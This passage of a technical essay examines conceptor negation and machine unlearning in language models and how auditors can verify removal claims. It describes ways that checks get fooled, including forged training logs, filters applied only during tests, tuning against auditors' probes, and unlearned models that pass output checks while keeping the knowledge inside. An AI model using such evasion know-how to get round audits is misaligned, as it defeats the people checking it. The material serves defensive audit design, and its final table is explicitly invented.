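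Llama models edited with ELM, RMU or MEMIT recovered almost all of the removed knowledge. On Gemma, MEMIT's result matched that of PISCES, but MEMIT had also cut the model's MMLU accuracy by 43 percent, so the poor recovery may partly reflect general damage. Even models edited with PISCES regained half to two thirds of the original accuracy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite four earlier studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which fine-tuning or adversarial prompts brought back supposedly removed knowledge.

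ELM's results are a warning about other tests. It had withstood linear probes and adversarial prompts, though on a different model and different topics.

Training on text that doesn't contain the removed answers can still restore them. Suppose, for example, that an edit deletes one direction u from a matrix W, leaving W' = W − Wuuᵀ. The edit removes only the vector Wu, which can be recovered from one training example whose activation has a component along u, together with the correct output. Every fact that depends on u then returns, including facts that the example didn't mention.

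A NOT folded into the weights is likely to be vulnerable in the same way. If the edited layers are the ones that read the pattern, the first of them still receives it at full strength. Training changes a layer's weights along the directions of its input, so training on text about the topic changes the weights most in the directions that NOT has shrunk.

Of the conceptor studies discussed so far, the one by Yifei and colleagues came closest to such a test. They continued training their filtered BERT and saw its bias score rise again, but they trained on general text and did not try to recover anything in particular. Kwon and colleagues report no relearning test for AI Engram, the weight edit most similar to a conceptor.

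### Data, guarantees and cost

Closed-form edits such as AI Engram take little compute because they need no gradients. Removing a tenth of TOFU from the 1-billion-parameter model took about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes to an hour for gradient methods. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the edit used about a thirtieth as much arithmetic as those methods. Memory becomes a problem in larger models, since each weight matrix with 4,096 inputs needs a covariance matrix of about 67 megabytes.

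| | NOT | Linear erasure (LEACE) | Approximate unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations, or weights if folded in | Activations | Weights | Weights |
| Data needed | Activations for the unwanted pattern | Activations with labels for the concept | Usually a forget set and a retain set; PISCES needs a sparse autoencoder | The whole retain set |
| Guarantee | Each direction shrinks by a known factor | No linear predictor beats a constant one on the fitting data | None for the whole network | Meets the strict standard by definition |
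| Reversible? | Soft: yes, by inverting I − C. Hard: no | Not from the erased activations | Not exactly, but further training often restores much of the knowledge | Only by learning the material again |
| Cost | One pass over the examples and one matrix inversion per filter | Similar; seconds for one layer | Minutes to about an hour for a 1-billion-parameter model | A full training run |

The reversibility row assumes that nobody has kept the original activations or an old copy of the model.

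## What could an auditor check after a pattern has been negated?

An operator who has negated a pattern can make two claims. The operation claim is that they computed a stated filter from stated data and applied it at a stated place. The removal claim is that the network no longer has the pattern. A claim is auditable if someone who doesn't trust the operator can test it from a record, and anyone who repeats the test gets the same answer. The operation claim is easy to audit for NOT, but the network can still have the pattern after NOT has been applied correctly.

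### The record to keep

The conceptor formula uses no random numbers and no training, so the same activations and aperture always give the same matrix, apart from rounding. An auditor who has the stored activations can recompute R, C and I − C and compare them with the operator's matrices. For that, the record must include:

- The data: every sentence, prompt and instruction, including any that the operator discarded.
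- The layer, whether its numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the filter acts on the residual stream or only on a block's output.
- The token positions. Razdan and Balamurugan averaged the activations over each answer. Averaging can only lower the variance in a direction, so conceptors fitted to averages generally have smaller eigenvalues than those fitted to single tokens.
- The centring, with the mean m itself.
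- The aperture, and whether R is a sum or an average. Yifei and colleagues' printed algorithm leaves this unclear.
- The gain β, and the mixing share s if the operator interpolates.
- The full map as the code applies it. The name "NOT" is not enough, because Postmus and Abreu print two formulas for it that disagree at most apertures.
- The numerical precision, software version and hardware.
- The settings that the operator tried and rejected.

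The precision matters because computers round after every addition, and different chips add in different orders. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated single training steps of small networks and measured how far the resulting weights differed. The difference was at most about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. With deterministic settings, it was exactly zero on the same type of chip but about 10⁻⁶ between two types.

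A conceptor can magnify such errors. Suppose the largest variance is 10,000 and rounding changes R by one ten-millionth of that, or 0.001. At α = 10, α⁻² is 0.01, so a direction that the pattern never uses could get the factor 0.001/0.011 ≈ 0.09 instead of 0. Computing C in 64-bit arithmetic avoids this problem.

A matching matrix shows only that C is the right matrix for the stored activations. To check that those activations came from the stated sentences, the auditor has to run the model again. Neither check shows whether the deployed model uses the filter. If the auditor can send activations through the filter, one random activation would expose a wrong map in exact arithmetic, because two different affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) almost never agree at a random point. But an operator who recognises the test could apply the filter only then. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025),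 a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes this kind of operator, one who controls the whole training pipeline and can alter its logs and adjust the final model to pass a check.

### Why the weights cannot settle the removal claim

Even if NOT becomes part of the weights, inspecting them may not show an auditor that the pattern is gone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot tell from the weights whether training data has been removed, because training can reach the same weights with or without that data. As a simple example, when a pattern is stored twice in Jaeger's reservoir, an auditor cannot tell from the matrices whether someone has deleted a copy.

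Ordinary training has the same problem because each step averages the updates from a batch of b examples. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single example. By Chebyshev's inequality, a batch's average update lies more than ε from the overall mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Two independent batches therefore produce updates within 2ε of each other with probability at least

(1 − σ²/(bε²))²

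as long as σ²/(bε²) is below 1. If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.81 for batches of 1,000 and 0.998 for batches of 100,000. A batch without the disputed example can thus produce almost the same step as a batch with it.

A training log alone does not solve the problem. The log lists the batch and the weights at every step, and an auditor recomputes each step, allowing a small tolerance for rounding. An operator could keep the old weights and list different batches, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they found replacement batches whose steps differed from the real ones by about one millionth.

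Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure. The procedure must ensure removal, and the operator must give evidence of having carried it out. Retraining on the retain set ensures removal by definition, but it is hard to prove that the retraining took place. An operator can easily prove that a soft NOT was applied, but this does not ensure removal because the filter is invertible.

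### Can an auditor detect a forged log?

Later work disputes how serious forging is in practice. Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor should accept no error, because the same random seeds, software and hardware reproduce a run exactly. Suliman and colleagues replied that the original hardware is often unavailable, so the tolerance should match the rounding errors that honest runs produce. Existing forgeries mostly fail this standard. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic and about 100 times larger in bfloat16. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect, and in bfloat16 the errors were sometimes no larger than rounding errors.

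A tolerance that is too tight also rejects honest operators. For example, an auditor might allow an error of 10⁻⁸, which is right for the auditor's own chip. An honest operator's log from another type of chip can differ by 10⁻⁶ and would fail the check.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that the data points that reproduce a given update within a tolerance ε fill a vanishing fraction of the space of possible data as ε shrinks. For linear regression and one-layer networks, their volume falls in proportion to ε or faster. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which an auditor could look for. This is compatible with the result of Thudi and colleagues, who let the batch size grow at a fixed tolerance instead of shrinking the tolerance at a fixed batch size.

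Another approach, *zkUnlearner* (2025), uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging. These approaches make procedures easier to audit, but they don't give an auditor a way to recognise unlearning from the final weights alone.

### The retrained model as a yardstick

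An auditor who has a retrained model could instead compare its behaviour with the edited model's. Auditors seldom have one, so *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable". It proposes testing whether the edited model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed.

The comparison may also have no single right answer. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set. They trained copies of a language model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each copy. The resulting change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. For linear regression, they prove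 that each step of gradient ascent enlarges the difference between two models trained in different orders, along the directions that the forget set uses, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

The proof does not cover methods that use a retain set, nor does it cover NOT, which takes no gradient steps. But like the methods the proof does cover, a negated conceptor uses only data for the unwanted pattern, so there is no reason to expect its result to match retraining.

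### How models pass checks without forgetting

An auditor who checks only a model's answers is easy to mislead. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built image classifiers whose answers looked as if they had unlearned something, although their internal representations had not changed. Three standard output checks accepted about 97 percent of these fakes.

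One check compares activations in the original and edited models. It measures which units are active, how far each activation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours have changed, and how well it fits among similar examples. An edit passes if at least two of these measures change more for the examples meant to be forgotten than for matched examples that were retained. The check accepted 98.9 percent of genuine attempts to unlearn a class and 94.9 percent of genuine attempts to unlearn individual images, and it rejected more than 99 percent of fake attempts. In one set of tests, removing the matched examples reduced the check's overall accuracy on class unlearning from 99.1 to 84.2 percent.

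Passing the check is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that the information is gone. A soft NOT with a wide aperture could pass by moving the unwanted pattern's activations much more than others, even though a linear readout could still recover all the information. Zhou and colleagues found that their check rejected further training on the forget set with correct labels, which preserves knowledge, more than 90 percent of the time, but they did not test an invertible filter like the soft NOT.

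Language models can also retain information after unlearning that no longer appears in their answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on every layer of models edited by various unlearning methods. The decoders still recovered much of the sensitive content, so the methods had mostly made the model's own output stage insensitive to it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 public unlearned models and found that the removed knowledge was more accessible inside most of them, including models that passed the usual tests, than inside models trained only on the retain set.

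That study also scored each model's internal access and found that higher scores predicted greater recovery under further training. But when the researchers trained models to lower the score, the score fell and recovery increased. The same could happen with NOT if an operator used the auditor's probes to choose the aperture. The auditor should withhold the test probes and prompts from whoever fits the filter.

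An audit can also disprove a claim without being able to confirm it. Under certified unlearning, the probabilities of any outcome with the edited model and with the reference model differ by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test this by repeatedly training a model with a random half of some candidate batches, unlearning those batches, and guessing which ones the model had seen. Good guesses establish a lower bound on ε.

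One method's proof holds only for convex losses. On a neural network, whose loss is not convex, the audit found an ε of at least 142.5, so the proof gave no useful guarantee there. For another method with a valid proof, the audit's lower bound on ε stayed near zero even when the method's settings allowed an ε of 100,000. A low bound may therefore mean good unlearning or a weak audit. Results also depend on the data. Gradient ascent on the forget set scored 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays and about 80 on images.

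### An audit in six steps

An audit of NOT can start with cheap calculations on the matrix and move on to tests of the model.

1. Compute the spectrum of the complete map, β(1 − c), at the layer where the filter runs. The map passes if it is below 1 in every direction that the operator claims to suppress, which requires c above 0.5 at β = 2. A pass shows how much the filter shrinks those directions. It leaves open whether they contain the pattern, and how the next block's normalisation changes their relative strength.

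2. Measure the effect on patterns to be kept. If Q is such a pattern's correlation matrix, NOT leaves the share tr((I − C)Q(I − C))/tr(Q) of its variance, before the gain. This formula uses the whole filter, while the overlap of leading directions can mislead. The estimate by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues that negating sentiment preserves at least 80 percent also covers depression, although the overlap there is 0.34, so even a hard removal of the leading sentiment directions would preserve only about 66 percent. A pass protects most of the variance of the patterns tested. It leaves open whether the filter damages other patterns, or small components that matter a lot.

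3. Train fresh linear and nonlinear probes at the filtered layer and at later ones. For a soft NOT, a low score from a linear probe at the filtered layer reflects only limited data or training, because the filter is invertible. The other probes are more informative. With 500 balanced test examples, an accuracy of 0.51 is consistent with a true accuracy of up to about 0.55. A pass shows that these probes can hardly read the concept. It leaves open stronger probes and information spread over several tokens.

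4. Compare the model's behaviour with a matched control that keeps the centre and gain but omits the matrix. A pass shows that the matrix itself reduces the pattern in the text. It leaves open whether other prompts would bring the pattern out. The sample must also be large enough. Four times as many questions as Razdan and Balamurugan used would roughly halve the width of their intervals. The auditor should also check the scoring instructions. Their original coherence rubric told the judge to ignore factual errors, but required an absence of hallucinations for the top score, so they had to score the answers again.

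5. Test tasks that should stay the same, including ones close to the unwanted pattern. A pass limits the damage on those tasks and leaves open the rest. The auditor should compare all the probabilities, not only the most likely answer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that image classifiers can give a forgotten class a suitably low probability and still reveal it through the probabilities of similar classes.

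6. Train the edited model briefly on related text that does not contain the test answers, and give a model that never learned the pattern the same training. A pass means that the edited model does not recover faster than the other one. It leaves open longer training and different data. If the filter is separate from the weights, the auditor should also ask who can switch it off, because no training is then necessary.

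### An invented audit sheet

Suppose an operator wants to suppress politeness in a language model and has found a direction along which polite texts have variance 1. The operator tries two apertures with a gain of 2. The conceptor's eigenvalue along that direction is 0.9 at α = 3 and 0.4 at α = 0.82. All the numbers in this sheet are invented.

| Check | No filter | Control without the matrix | α = 3 | α = 0.82 |
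|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gain along the direction | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Gap between polite and rude averages | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Variance kept in formality, before the gain | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| Nonlinear probe four layers later | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Politeness of the text, 0 to 100 | 68 | 53 | 41 | 51 |
| Accuracy on retained tasks | 71% | 71% | 70% | 71% |
| Politeness after brief further training | 69 | 65 | 63 | 66 |

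The third row assumes that a tenth of the variance in formality lies along the politeness direction and that the filter does not change the rest.

At α = 0.82, the signal leaves the filter 20 percent stronger than it entered, although the filter is called NOT. Politeness in the text still fell from 68 to 51, but the control accounts for 15 of those 17 points, so the matrix contributed at most a little. Normalisation might undo the 20 percent increase, however. If most of the activation lies in directions that the gain doubles, normalisation in the next block roughly halves everything, leaving the politeness signal at about 0.6 of its original strength.

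At α = 3, the filter leaves 0.2 of the signal, and the text scores 12 points lower on politeness than under the control. If the 95 percent interval for that difference ran from −17 to −7, the auditor could confirm that the matrix suppresses politeness on these prompts. The claim that it removes politeness fails, because a probe four layers later still detects politeness with 88 percent accuracy, and brief training brings back most of the polite text.

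### Does conceptor steering give auditable control?

In their May paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say that steering through activations is attractive "for safety-critical applications where controllability must be both precise and auditable". They also call conceptor steering a practically safer alternative to steering with a single direction.

It is fair to call the operation itself auditable, because the formula is short and an outsider can recompute the matrix. But this is not an advantage over simpler methods. A steering vector for the smaller Gemma model has 2,304 numbers, whereas a conceptor has 5.3 million, or about 460,000 if one stores only the 200 directions that its sentences span. LEACE also has a closed form, and it comes with a guarantee about what linear predictors can recover.

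A claim of precision requires evidence about the model's behaviour. The May study measured overlaps, steering success and fluency, but did not compare the filter with a matched control, train fresh probes on filtered activations or test recovery. The study also describes steering as reversible, which lets an operator undo a mistake but means an auditor needs evidence that the filter stays on.

Razdan and Balamurugan came closer to a full audit by examining the complete spectrum and using a matched control and fresh linear probes. They recommend that researchers report the whole transformation, remove only the component they want to credit, and measure how the behaviour changes. Their own filter failed the first step because it expanded every direction. They could discover this because a conceptor's operation is easy to inspect, which is an advantage of the method.
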